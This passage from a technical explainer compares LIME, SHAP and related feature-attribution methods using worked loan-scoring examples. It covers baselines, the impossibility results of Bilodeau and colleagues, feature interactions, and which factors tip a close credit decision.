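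LIME favors the copies most like the applicant, while kernel SHAP favors those that keep either nearly all of the applicant's values or nearly none. Kernel SHAP also forces the formula to match the baseline score and the applicant's score exactly, so its weights add up to the difference between the two scores.

LIME and SHAP therefore define a contribution differently. In LIME for tables, a contribution is the difference in average score between copies inside the applicant's bin and copies outside it. The baseline is the mixture of values in the other bins, which LIME takes from the training data. In SHAP, a contribution is the average change in the score when the applicant's value replaces a baseline value. The user chooses the background cases that supply the baseline values.

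For a linear classifier, the SHAP value is the coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average background value. The applicant with a debt ratio of 55%, in a classifier that adds 0.2 points of risk for each percentage point, could get any of these weights:

| Method | Weight of the debt ratio |
|---|---|
| LIME with four bins | +3.3 |
| LIME with five bins | 0.0 |
| SHAP, compared with all applicants (average ratio 50%) | +1.0 |
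| SHAP, compared with approved applicants (average ratio 30%) | +5.0 |
| SHAP, compared with declined applicants (average ratio 70%) | −3.0 |

The example is invented, including the averages for approved and declined applicants. All five numbers are correct, but each comes from a different comparison. An applicant who receives only the number cannot know which comparison produced it, and would probably be surprised to learn that their debt counted in their favor.

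### What a positive or zero weight does not imply

A feature's weight does not necessarily predict how the score would change if the feature changed, although people often read it that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a large family of methods. For example, if high debt has a positive weight, it does not follow that less debt would mean a lower score.

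The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its weights always add up to the difference between the score and the average baseline score. It is linear if, whenever the classifier is a sum of separate effects, each factor gets the weight it would have if its effect were the whole classifier. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients, which is used mostly for neural networks, moves in a straight line from a baseline case, such as a black image, to the actual case and adds up how much each factor changes the score along the way.

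The first further assumption is that the factor can vary continuously around the case and that some of the baseline values lie outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the set of classifiers that might be in use includes ones that behave in any given way near the case and follow a simple pattern of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear formulas do not.

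A user who sees only the weight may want to know whether the score rises or falls as debt increases from its present level. Any rule for answering has one worst-case success rate for classifiers where the score rises and another for those where it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these two rates can't add up to more than 100%. Tossing a coin already reaches that limit, with 50% for each, and so does always answering "rises", with 100% and 0%.

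With a single factor, completeness requires the weight to equal the applicant's score minus the average baseline score. Suppose two classifiers both give the applicant 20%, but near the applicant's level of debt, the score rises with debt in one and falls in the other. Scores far from that level can be anything, so suppose they bring the average to 15% in both classifiers. The weight is then +5 in both. If the average were 20%, the weight would be zero, however sharply the score responds to debt near the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to many factors and showed that any behavior near the case is compatible with any weight.

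A positive weight does not imply that raising the factor would raise the score, and a zero weight does not imply that the score is insensitive to it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. The rules may well have had no effect, but the Shapley values can't establish that.

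Bilodeau and colleagues also examined whether weights mislead outside these worst cases, including in classifiers trained on real data. They proved that even for a very simple family of curves, with one randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the weight is wrong more than a quarter of the time. They also ran experiments on five datasets of tables, including one on credit approval, and three of images. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and picked 20 test cases. To get the true answers, they varied one factor at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the scores. They then checked whether the weights could predict which direction raised the score and whether the score was unusually sensitive to the factor.

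SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and two methods based on the slope of the score at the case did much better on some of the tables but not all. On images, none of the methods clearly beat guessing. The experiments suggest that the theorem matters in practice, though they don't show that SHAP fails for every trained classifier. A user who knows that the classifier is simple can learn more from the weights, as Günther and colleagues found for shallow trees.

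The theorem does not cover LIME, because LIME is not complete. The experiments also used a different version of LIME from the default for tables, one that drew its copies from close around the case and used no bins. The default version can be misread in the same way. Suppose that the estimated risk rises steeply with debt up to a ratio of 80% and then declines slightly. An applicant at 90% is in the top bin, where the average estimated risk is still well above that of the other bins. LIME therefore gives the debt ratio a positive weight, although a little more debt would lower this applicant's estimated risk.

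Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the classifier directly. To find out what happens if the applicant's debt falls, someone can lower the debt and look at the new score. They also calculated how many queries it takes to detect, with over 90% reliability, that a 5% change in a factor can shift the output by more than 1%. Ten factors changing together require about 20,000 queries, if the score never changes faster than the factors do. By their formula, a single factor requires only five. LIME uses 5,000 queries to produce a list that doesn't show what happens if the debt falls. A lender can easily make five queries, but applicants usually can't query the classifier themselves.

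### Tests against known answers

Two studies from 2026 compared explanations with classifiers whose workings the researchers knew. In the heart-attack study, Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied LIME and kernel SHAP to their readable model, which adds up a curve for each factor and a term for some pairs of factors. They could therefore calculate exactly how important each factor was overall.

LIME's ranking had a correlation of about 0.63 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, so it put about 81% of pairs of factors in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. More samples did not improve the correlation. Kernel SHAP started at 0.72 with 25 samples and reached 0.87 with 500. LIME's ten most important factors had an overlap of 0.45 with the true ten, measured as the number of shared factors divided by the number of distinct factors across both lists. This means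 the lists shared about six factors, although Bin Tareaf and colleagues describe it as getting roughly half of the top ten wrong.

This is much worse than the 90% that LIME's inventors reported in 2016, when LIME only had to find a few words. The heart-attack model uses a few dozen factors, most with some effect, so LIME had to get the relative sizes of those effects right. However, the comparison used importances combined over many people, so it doesn't show how accurate the list was for any one person.

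Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, tested individual cases. The simplest of their three models has six unrelated factors, each between −1 and 1. The output is the sum of the first and second factors when the sixth is zero or below, and the sum of the third and fourth when the sixth is above zero. The fifth has no effect. Besides the sixth, exactly two factors are therefore active in any one case, and Amoukou and Brunel checked how many of them were among the two with the largest weights.

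| Method | Active factors found |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 41% |
| One global ranking for all cases | 50% |
| LIME | 53% |
| Amoukou and Brunel's regional method | 97% |

Garreau and von Luxburg's formula explains why LIME has difficulty here. In about half of LIME's copies, the switch is set the opposite way from the case, so the inactive factors affect the output. With the default kernel for six factors, LIME gives an active factor about 52% of its full effect and an inactive factor about 48% of the effect it would have if the switch were flipped, which makes the two almost impossible to tell apart.

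SHAP's result of 41% is harder to explain, because the definition of SHAP can't fully account for it. In half of the orders in which SHAP can add the factors, it sets the switch before adding a given inactive factor, which then changes nothing. In the other half, the switch still varies with the background cases, and the inactive factor counts at half strength. On average, an inactive factor gets 25% of its potential effect and an active one gets 75%. A ranking by these exact values would find about 80% of the active factors. Amoukou and Brunel's main point still holds, since SHAP does give weight to factors that play no part in the case.

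The paper's own method retrains the model without each factor in turn and records how much worse the prediction for each case becomes. It then groups cases with similar patterns and averages the results within each group. The method is well suited to a model with two clearly separate regions. On the hardest of the three models, which multiplies factors together, its success rate fell to 67%, compared with 44% for both SHAP and LIME. Unlike SHAP and LIME, it produces weights that show how much the predictions in a region depend on a factor, but not whether the factor raised or lowered the applicant's score.

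## Can a list of weights show how factors interact?

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In the loan example worked by hand, a short credit history adds 3 points of risk for an applicant with high debt and nothing for anyone else. LIME gave the short history a weight of +1.8, and SHAP gave it +1.5. Both numbers are averages of 3 and 0, so an applicant can't tell from either that the short history adds risk only because of the high debt.

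Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Can I Trust You More?*, define interaction for groups of two or more factors. The factors in a group interact if their joint effect cannot be written as a sum of formulas that each leave out at least one of them. For two factors, this means that the joint effect is not one amount for the first plus another for the second.

Whether factors interact can also depend on the choice of output. Suppose the total in a logistic regression, before its conversion into a probability, starts at −4 and each of two factors adds 2. The probability is then 2% with neither factor, 12% with one and 50% with both. The factors interact in the probability, which LIME normally explains, even though they don't interact in the total.

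### Three rules and their lists

Three hypothetical classifiers use only two yes/no factors, A and B. They give a score of 1 to the cases they flag and 0 to all others. The first flags a case only if it has both factors, the second if it has either, and the third if it has both or neither. The case to explain has both, so all three classifiers flag it.

| Version of the case | "Both" | "Either" | "Both or neither" |
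|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the four versions are equally common among LIME's copies, and each changed factor multiplies a copy's closeness by w. As in the loan example, the weight of A is the average score of the copies with A minus the average score of the copies without it, with closer copies counting more.

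- **"Both":** Copies with A average 1/(1 + w), since only those that also have B score 1. Copies without A all score 0. The weight is 1/(1 + w).
- **"Either":** Copies with A all score 1, and copies without A average 1/(1 + w). The weight is w/(1 + w).
- **"Both or neither":** Copies with A average 1/(1 + w), and copies without A average w/(1 + w). The weight is (1 − w)/(1 + w).

B always gets the same weight as A, because the rules treat the two factors alike. With LIME's default kernel width for two factors, w is 0.64:

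| | "Both" | "Either" | "Both or neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME weight of each factor | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| R² of the surrogate | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Shapley value of each factor, measured from "neither" | ½ | ½ | 0 |

In each of LIME's three lists, A and B have equal weights in favor of the flag, but the classifiers respond differently when the case changes. Under the first rule, removing either factor clears the flag. Under the second, the flag clears only when both factors are removed. Under the third, removing one factor clears the flag, but removing both leaves it in place.

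The size of the weights also doesn't reveal the rule. Take a fourth classifier that starts at 0.20 and adds 0.39 for each factor. Its LIME weights are 0.39 and 0.39, the same as for the "either" classifier. If the case loses A, the additive classifier's score falls from 0.98 to 0.59, while the "either" classifier's score stays at 1. Two weights of 0.61 could not come from an additive classifier, because together the factors would change the probability by 1.22, which is impossible. But if the "both" classifier's score rose by only 0.5 instead of 1, its weights would be about 0.30, and an additive classifier could have the same weights.

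R² is a better clue, since it is 1 for the additive classifier and 0.56 for the "either" classifier. For the third rule it is 0.09, which is too low to rely on the weights at all. A low R² shows that the surrogate has missed something, but it doesn't show what the surrogate missed.

The weights also depend on how common the factors are. Suppose A and B each stand for a value in the top quarter, as with LIME's default bins for numbers. Then only a quarter of the copies have A, and a quarter have B. Each factor's weight becomes 0.34 for "both", 0.66 for "either" and −0.32 for "both or neither". The 0.34 also follows from a formula that Garreau and von Luxburg proved for classifiers that multiply their factors together. "Either" now has larger weights than "both", the reverse of the earlier order. Under "both or neither", both factors appear to count against the flag, although taking away either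 one would remove it.

Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over all orders of adding the factors, are the same for the first two rules. Under "both", the factor added second gets all the credit, while under "either", the one added first does. Each factor is first in half of the orders, so its value is ½ in both cases. Under "both or neither", the first factor added lowers the score by 1 and the second raises it by 1, so each averages zero and a user would conclude that neither factor mattered.

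The weights depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the "both" rule, written as the product of two factors, to show that two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. Measured from "neither", the factors get ½ each. Measured from "A only", A gets 0 and B gets 1, because only B has changed. From that second baseline, the "either" rule gives 0 and 0, and "both or neither" gives 0 and 1. This separates "both" from "either", but makes "both" and "both or neither" look the same. The lists from both baselines together are enough to tell the three rules apart, but the number of possible baselines doubles with each added factor.

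### How often interactions matter

A random forest trained on the passengers of the Titanic gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of survival. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, explained this with Break Down, a method that starts from the average prediction and fills in a passenger's details one at a time. Traveling second class lowered the boy's chance by about 7 points when they entered his class before his age, but raised it by 48 points when they entered his class after his age. When they entered age and class together, the pair added 53.5 points. That leaves an increase of about 2 points for his sex, which had lowered his chance by 19 points in both earlier explanations.

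They also report that LIME and SHAP gave opposite signs to all three factors for this boy. That may be a mistake, because LIME's list shows being male as strongly favoring survival, and far fewer men than women survived. If LIME's weights were for death instead of survival, all three signs would agree with SHAP's. The two Break Down lists are better evidence, since they come from the same method and differ only in the order of the factors.

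To find out how common such cases are, Gosiewska and Biecek trained four models on each of 28 two-class datasets and explained 50 predictions per model, for a total of 5,600 explanations. One model was a random forest, and the other three were boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. If each small tree consists of a single question, the model is additive, while trees two or three questions deep can represent interactions. Their extended method, iBreakDown, lists two factors as a pair when their interaction is larger than the separate effect of either.

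| Model | Explanations with at least one interaction |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees, one question deep (additive) | 15% |
| Boosted trees, two questions deep | 33% |
| Boosted trees, three questions deep | 46% |
| Random forest | 51% |

Gosiewska and Biecek write that about 71% of the explanations contained interactions, but the counts in their tables come to 2,036, or 36%. Even this figure could be too low, because it leaves out interactions that are smaller than the factors' separate effects. It could also be too high, because the 15% for the additive model must be false alarms. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute these to correlations in the data, but that doesn't fit the pattern very well. On a dataset of spam e-mail, iBreakDown reported interactions in all 50 explanations of the additive model and in only 5 of the 150 explanations of the other models, although all four were trained on the same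 data. On a dataset of loan applicants, it found none for the additive model and between 13 and 17 in 50 for each of the others. For lending, it therefore seems a fair guess that around three in ten explanations contain interactions at least this large.

*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) measured how wrong the weights are. It tested LIME, SHAP and three other methods on 2,000 random formulas in which the contribution of every factor and every interacting group was known. The error grew for all five methods as the formulas gained factors, interactions and larger interacting groups. SHAP was the most accurate. LIME failed to produce explanations for many of the formulas, mostly the complicated ones, so its average understates its error.

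They also trained models with a known structure on real data, including house prices, re-arrests and home-equity credit. They measured error on a scale where 0 means the weights are in exactly the right proportions and 1 means they are unrelated to the truth. On the tabular data, SHAP's error was never above 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95. On small digit images, SHAP scored 0.05 and LIME 0.25.

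The scoring method favored SHAP, however. When two factors interacted, Carmichael and Scheirer added their weights and compared the sum with the pair's true joint contribution. SHAP's ½ and ½ would get a perfect score for the "both" classifier and for the "either" classifier. The method put LIME at a disadvantage because the researchers multiplied each coefficient by the factor's value to get its contribution, which isn't how LIME's default lists for tables work. So the results show that SHAP can get the total for an interacting group right, but not that a reader could tell how the group works.

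Additive lists work well when the classifier is additive or nearly additive, because each weight then depends only on its own factor. How many useful classifiers are like this depends on the data. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studied neural additive models, which are neural networks that compute a separate effect for each factor and add them up. Networks that also allowed interactions were much more accurate. In the heart-attack study, however, a model with terms for only some pairs of factors performed about as well as the best black box.

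### Reporting the interaction as well

The obvious reply is to put the interaction on the list. For two factors, the pairwise interaction term is

interaction = score(A and B) − score(A only) − score(B only) + score(neither)

This is the effect of A when B is present minus the effect of A when B is absent. It is zero if the factors simply add up. For the three classifiers, measured from "neither", the full account is:

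| | "Both" | "Either" | "Both or neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with neither factor | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of A alone | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Effect of B alone | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| **Score with both factors** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

The three rules now look different, and the first four rows are enough to work out the score of every version of the case. In the loan example, the interaction between high debt and short history is 20.4 − 17.4 − 14.4 + 14.4, or +3.0 points.

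The interaction term doesn't show how two factors act together unless the separate effects are also given. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) gives an example in which the baseline is an average over equally common cases. For a case with both factors, the "either" classifier has an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. For a case with A but not B, the "both" classifier has the same interaction, 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25. But A and B can replace each other in the first case, while in the second the absence of B stops A from having an effect.

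Oh suggests keeping the list of factors and adding a label to each. The label is based on comparing the factor's effect when everything else is at the baseline with its effect when the other factors have the case's values. With "neither" as the baseline, A has effects of 0 and +1 under the "both" rule, which Oh labels "amplified". Under "either", the effects are +1 and 0, and the label is "redundant", because B alone would be enough. Under "both or neither", they are −1 and +1, and the label is "reversed". Other labels cover factors that act the same way in both situations, that other factors switch off, or that do nothing.

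To see whether the labels add anything, Oh looked for pairs of factors with almost the same SHAP value in random forests trained on four real datasets, including insurance charges and house prices. Between 45% and 57% of these pairs had different labels. For insurance charges, smoking had a large effect of its own, and its interaction with the customer's other details changed sign at a body-mass index of 30, which a list with one number for smoking can't show.

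Labeling ten factors with 100 background cases takes about 3,100 queries, fewer than LIME's usual 5,000. The labels aren't always right. On models that Oh trained on data from known rules, the method correctly identified about three-quarters of the redundant factors and a similar share of those that another factor had switched off. The labels also depend on the smallest effect that the user considers relevant. When Oh set this threshold at 1% of the score's typical spread, the labels agreed with the true rule 60–70% of the time, compared with 97% with a threshold of 20%.

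### Interactions among many factors

With more than two factors, the interaction between A and B may itself depend on the others. The Shapley interaction index deals with this by averaging, as the Shapley value does. For factors i and j, it is

I(i, j) = Σ [ |T|! (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T) ]

Here d and v are defined as in the Shapley value formula, and T is a set of factors that includes neither i nor j. The second bracket is the pairwise interaction term, calculated with the factors in T present. The first bracket gives each size of T the same total influence. The related Banzhaf index counts every set T equally.

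Because the index is an average, it can hide interactions among three or more factors, just as a list of single weights can hide interactions between two. If a classifier flags a case only when A, B and C are all present, the index measured from "none" is +½ for each of the three pairs, even though no pair has any effect without the third factor. The index can be extended to triples and larger groups, and several variants differ in how they divide up the effects of groups too large to list.

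These indices are good at finding interacting pairs when there are few factors. Oh trained three types of model on data from formulas with eight factors and known interactions. The k-SII index ranked the true pairs at the top with a precision of 94–95%. Oh's own pair measure reached 86–91%, and Oh doesn't claim it detects interactions better.

### Trees and layered lists

Another way to include interactions is to replace LIME's linear surrogate with a decision tree, which can reproduce all three two-factor rules exactly. For "either", the tree checks whether the case has A and, if not, whether it has B. *FAT Forensics* (2019), a paper on a Python toolbox, compares the two kinds of surrogate on an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. The tree followed the nearby boundary between the classes better than LIME's linear formula did, and it produced conditions on the factors instead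 of weights.

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, fit one tree to the probabilities of several classes at once, so that the explanations for different classes can't contradict one another. They tested it on a neural network that recognizes objects in images. Users can ask the tree different questions, such as why the network chose one class over another. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a tree-structured neural network and explains that a surrogate is difficult to choose because it must be simple enough to read, yet flexible enough to follow the classifier near the case.

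A tree shows how factors combine only if the reader sees enough of it. For a case with both factors, the path through the "either" tree has one condition, "has A". The path leaves out B, which would have been enough by itself, and it would leave out A if the tree started with B. The usual way of growing a tree also has trouble with "both or neither", because it adds one question at a time, choosing the one that best separates high scores from low ones. If all the copies count equally, neither A nor B alone separates the scores, so the tree may start with an irrelevant factor.

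Tsang and colleagues keep the list of weights and add interactions in layers. Their method, Mahé, makes altered copies of the case and fits a small neural network to the classifier's scores. It then looks for factors that feed strongly into the same unit of this network, which suggests that they interact. The user first sees an ordinary list of single factors, such as LIME's. Mahé then freezes those weights and adds the strongest interaction, fitted to the remaining error, then the next strongest, and so on. The user sees R² at each level and can stop when the fit is good enough.

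This would work well for the two-factor rules. With LIME's lists as the first level, R² starts at 0.76, 0.56 and 0.09, and adding the pair raises it to 1 in all three cases. A reader of the third list would see that the single weights explained almost nothing. However, the explanation would still include the frozen weights, and 0.22 for each factor would still poorly describe what that factor does.

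### Language models with hundreds of inputs

Interactions are hard to avoid in text. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that weigh single words attribute the positive tone to "never" and "fails", although each is negative by itself. The SPEX method finds that the two words matter as a pair.

Checking every possible group of inputs becomes impractical at around 20 inputs, and a film review can have several hundred words. SPEX handles about 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few groups matter. It masks different sets of words, sends each masked text to the language model and records the output. It chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, a scheme for recovering a message from a noisy signal. In SPEX, the signal is the changes in the model's output, and the message is the list of words that interact. The resulting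 surrogate has a few terms, each for one word or one group of words.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two sets of questions about written passages, using small language models. They masked words or sentences at random 10,000 times for each text and checked how well each surrogate predicted the model's output. On long texts, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods without interactions. In one example with 128 sentences, human annotators judged that the answer to the question depended on three of them. SPEX identified those three as the most important group of three.

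They also asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, about a harmless version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model answered wrongly 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of the word "trolley", which would not have helped a developer much. SPEX found a group of words that included both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

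SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for a text with 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number about tenfold. They noticed that when a large group of words matters to a language model, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. In tests on film reviews and image captions, they took the strongest groups and dropped one member at a time. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the strongest. Boosted trees are good at learning this kind of pattern, so ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs for randomly masked texts and then extracts the interactions from the trees.

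Across four datasets, ProxySPEX reproduced the models' outputs about 15–25% better than the Lasso, which gives weights only to single inputs. As Butler and colleagues added more masked texts, the Lasso soon stopped improving, while ProxySPEX kept improving. This is good evidence that the Lasso was missing real interactions, not just short of data. ProxySPEX could still miss a rule like "both or neither". If all masked versions count equally, that rule has a pair effect but no single effects, so the trees ProxySPEX uses have no single effects to guide them to the pair.

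*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach with a method called ProxySHAP. It also fits boosted trees, but it calculates their interactions with a faster exact formula and can then correct for the difference between the trees and the real model. Its estimates had lower errors than ProxySPEX's across 54 datasets, including tables, text and images. The correction gets noisier as the groups get larger. For groups of k factors out of d, the upper bound on the noise is proportional to d to the power k − 1, so with 20 factors it is 20 times higher for triples than for pairs. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 factors.

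### Completeness against brevity

Even if every interaction were estimated perfectly, there would be too many to fit in the short list that LIME was meant to produce. With 20 factors, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Adding the single factors makes 1,350 numbers, without counting groups of four or more.

Most of the numbers may be close to zero, but ProxySPEX still needed about 200 terms to describe a model's response to one review or captioned image without losing accuracy. Kang and colleagues concede that reading interactions by hand can be slow. Oh reduces computing time by first measuring how strongly each factor interacts with all the others combined, then checking pairs only among the top 12. For a house-price dataset with 226 columns, that cuts the number of pairs from 25,425 to 66, though a reader would still want far fewer.

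Interactions between factors can also make the shortest adequate explanation slow to find. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* studies how to find the smallest set of factors that guarantees a classification whatever values the other factors take. This is much easier for neural additive models than for neural networks in general, but once the model allows interactions, even only among small groups of factors, the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of factors. The paper's algorithms are fast for some restricted types of network, so a developer can avoid the worst cases by choosing the model with explanation in mind.

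An interaction doesn't always make the list longer. In the loan example, LIME's list had two entries and could not reproduce all four scores. A list with an interaction has two entries as well:

1. High debt: +3.0
2. High debt together with short history: +3.0

Adding these entries to the baseline of 14.4 gives the right score for every version of the applicant. The applicant could also see that a longer credit history would remove only the second entry, while paying off the debt would remove both.

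## Why can the list miss the factors that tipped a close decision?

The declined applicant missed the loan by 0.4 points. The three-item list gave high debt (6.0 points), short credit history (3.0) and high card use (2.0), and left out the recent credit inquiry, which added only 0.6. But without the inquiry, the estimate would have been 19.8%, and the lender would have approved the loan.

A LIME weight shows how much a factor moved the score. Removing the factor would change the decision only if the score then crossed the threshold, which LIME doesn't use.

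### Comparing each factor with the margin

A tipping factor is one that changes the decision if it alone goes back to its baseline value. When a classifier adds up its factors, finding the tipping factors takes one subtraction and a comparison. Write *s* for the score, *t* for the threshold and *c* for a factor's contribution. Without the factor, the score would be *s* − *c*. The lender declines anyone at or above *t*, so the decision changes exactly when *s* − *c* is less than *t*, or

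c > s − t

A factor tips a refusal by itself if its contribution is larger than the margin, which is 0.4 here. The inquiry meets this condition, as do high debt, short history and high card use. Long job tenure doesn't, because it lowered the estimate. Without it the applicant would have scored 21.6%.

If the lender moves the threshold, the tipping factors change, but the applicant's score and list stay the same:

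| Threshold | Margin | Factors that tip the decision alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | Debt, history, card use, inquiry |
| 19% | 1.4 | Debt, history, card use |
| 18% | 2.4 | Debt, history |
| 16% | 4.4 | Debt |
| 12% | 8.4 | None |

With the threshold at 12%, even removing the high debt would leave the applicant at 14.4%, so only a combination of changes would alter the decision. High debt and short history together account for 9.0 points, which is enough. High debt, card use and the inquiry account for 8.6, which is just enough. Each of these combinations is a counterfactual set, meaning that changing all of its factors alters the decision but changing only some of them does not. The inquiry can therefore still matter at 12%, but only in combination with other factors.

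A longer list would include the inquiry, but an applicant who saw all five factors still couldn't tell whether 0.6 points made a difference, because the same five numbers apply to every row of the table. They would also need the score and the threshold, or at least the margin.

Whether the inquiry tips the decision also depends on the applicant's other characteristics. If this person had only just started their job, their score would be 21.6%, which is 1.6 points over the cutoff, and they would be denied even without the inquiry. The inquiry therefore tips the decision only when the applicant is better qualified. A single factor can also tip an approval. Someone with the same record but no inquiry scores 19.8% and gets the loan because of their long job tenure, without which they would score 21.0% and be denied.

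So far each factor has been either present or absent. When a factor can change by degrees, its weight helps show how far it has to move to change the answer. Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a classifier that answers yes if 0.45 times the first factor plus 0.1 times the second is at least 0.5. Both factors run from 0 to 1, and the case has 1 for both, so its score is 0.55. LIME and SHAP give the first factor much more weight. Lowering the first factor by about 11% changes the answer, but so does lowering the second by just over half. In the loan example, if the effects were proportional, the applicant could get under the threshold by reducing the excess debt by about 7%, the excess card use by a little over 20%, or the effect of the inquiry by two-thirds. A large weight is helpful here because it identifies the factor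 that needs the smallest proportional change, though that change may not be the easiest to make.

### When several factors tip the same decision

With a threshold of 20%, the applicant would have got the loan if any one of four factors had been absent. The classifier adds up the factors in no particular order, so the inquiry is no more the tipping factor than the other three, even though it is the smallest.

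Each of the four factors is what Mothilal and Tan, borrowing from the philosophy of causation, call a "but-for" cause, because the refusal would not have happened without it. They contrast this with an "actual cause", a weaker notion that requires a factor to make a difference only for some values of the other factors. At the 12% threshold, the inquiry is an actual cause but not a but-for cause. Neither notion ranks the four factors or divides the blame among them.

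One way to choose is to ask for a contrast. White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, rely on Tim Miller's review of more than 250 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller's main finding was that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. For a rejected applicant, the obvious alternative is approval. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, suggest that such a customer may want to know how they differ from similar customers whose applications succeeded, while a regulator looking at the same classifier may want evidence of discrimination.

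Suppose a second applicant has the same debt, credit history, card use and job tenure, but no recent inquiry. This person scores 19.8% and gets the loan. The inquiry is the only difference between the two, so it fully explains why only one got the loan. High debt doesn't explain the difference in outcome, because both applicants have it.

But the answer depends on who the second person is. Someone identical except for low card use would score 18.4% and also get the loan, and comparing the applicant with that person would make card use the explanation. If "near-identical" means closest in score, the applicant without the inquiry is the best match. If it means differing in the fewest factors, there are four equally good matches, one for each tipping factor. Timing can also settle which comparison to use. If the inquiry came last week and nothing else has changed since, the natural comparison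 is with the applicant's own record from two weeks ago, and the inquiry did tip the decision.

A contrastive answer can also mislead. An applicant who hears only about the inquiry may conclude that the rest of their record is fine, then apply to a lender with a 16% threshold and be refused again. High debt was the biggest reason they were near the threshold, so knowing about both the debt and the inquiry could help them decide what to do next.

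### A large weight with no effect, and an effect with no weight

When factors interact, the margin test has to use the drop in the score when one factor alone is removed from the actual case. A weight that averages over many altered cases may be quite different from that drop. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, use three invented classifiers to show how large the difference can be.

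Each uses three yes/no factors, here called A, B and C, which count as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The decision is yes if the score is at least 1. The case to explain has all three factors, and the baseline has none. The scores are:

- **First classifier:** A + B + 10AC + 10BC
- **Second classifier:** AB
- **Third classifier:** A + B − 2AB − AC − BC + 3ABC

Working out the formulas for every version of the case gives:

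| Factors present | First score | Second score | Third score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 22 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the first score, C has the largest Shapley value. It adds nothing when it comes first, 10 when second and 20 when last, for an average of 10. A and B get 6 each. But C never affects the decision, because C alone leaves the score at 0, and A or B alone raises it to the threshold of 1. The margin test gives the right answer if it uses the actual drop, because the case is 21 points above the threshold and removing C lowers the score by only 20.

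The obvious remedy is to explain the decision instead of the score, by giving SHAP a 1 for every yes and a 0 for every no. For the first classifier, SHAP then assigns ½ to A, ½ to B and 0 to C, the irrelevant factor.

This fixes only the first problem. The first classifier's decision now follows the "either" rule from the previous section, and the second's follows the "both" rule. As before, the two rules give the same Shapley values, here ½, ½ and 0, although removing A alone changes only the second decision.

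The third classifier has the same values, ½, ½ and 0, but here removing any one of A, B or C turns the yes into a no. All three factors tip this decision, yet the list makes C look irrelevant. C gets a zero because adding it raises the decision from 0 to 1 in two of the six possible orders, lowers it from 1 to 0 in two others and has no effect in the last two.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) includes two more classifiers like the third formula, which looks contrived on its own. In each, only one factor is relevant to the prediction, but SHAP gives that factor a score of zero and gives the irrelevant ones nonzero scores. Arbitrarily many such classifiers exist, although that doesn't show how often one turns up in practice.

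Fernández-Loría and colleagues used SHAP throughout, so it is worth checking what LIME would do. Assume that the eight versions of the case are equally common among LIME's copies. The default kernel width for three factors then multiplies a copy's closeness by 0.74 for each change, and the weights are:

| What LIME explains | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier's score | 6.7 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
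| First classifier's decision | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Second classifier's decision | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Third classifier's decision | 0.27 | 0.27 | −0.16 |

LIME fully shares the first problem, since it also puts C at the top of the list for a decision that C can't affect. The second problem is weaker with LIME, as it was with the two-factor classifiers. The weights differ, but you can't work out the rule from them. The third problem is worse with LIME, because C gets a negative weight, which suggests that it counted against the yes, even though removing it would have produced a no.

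### Two loans with the same top factors

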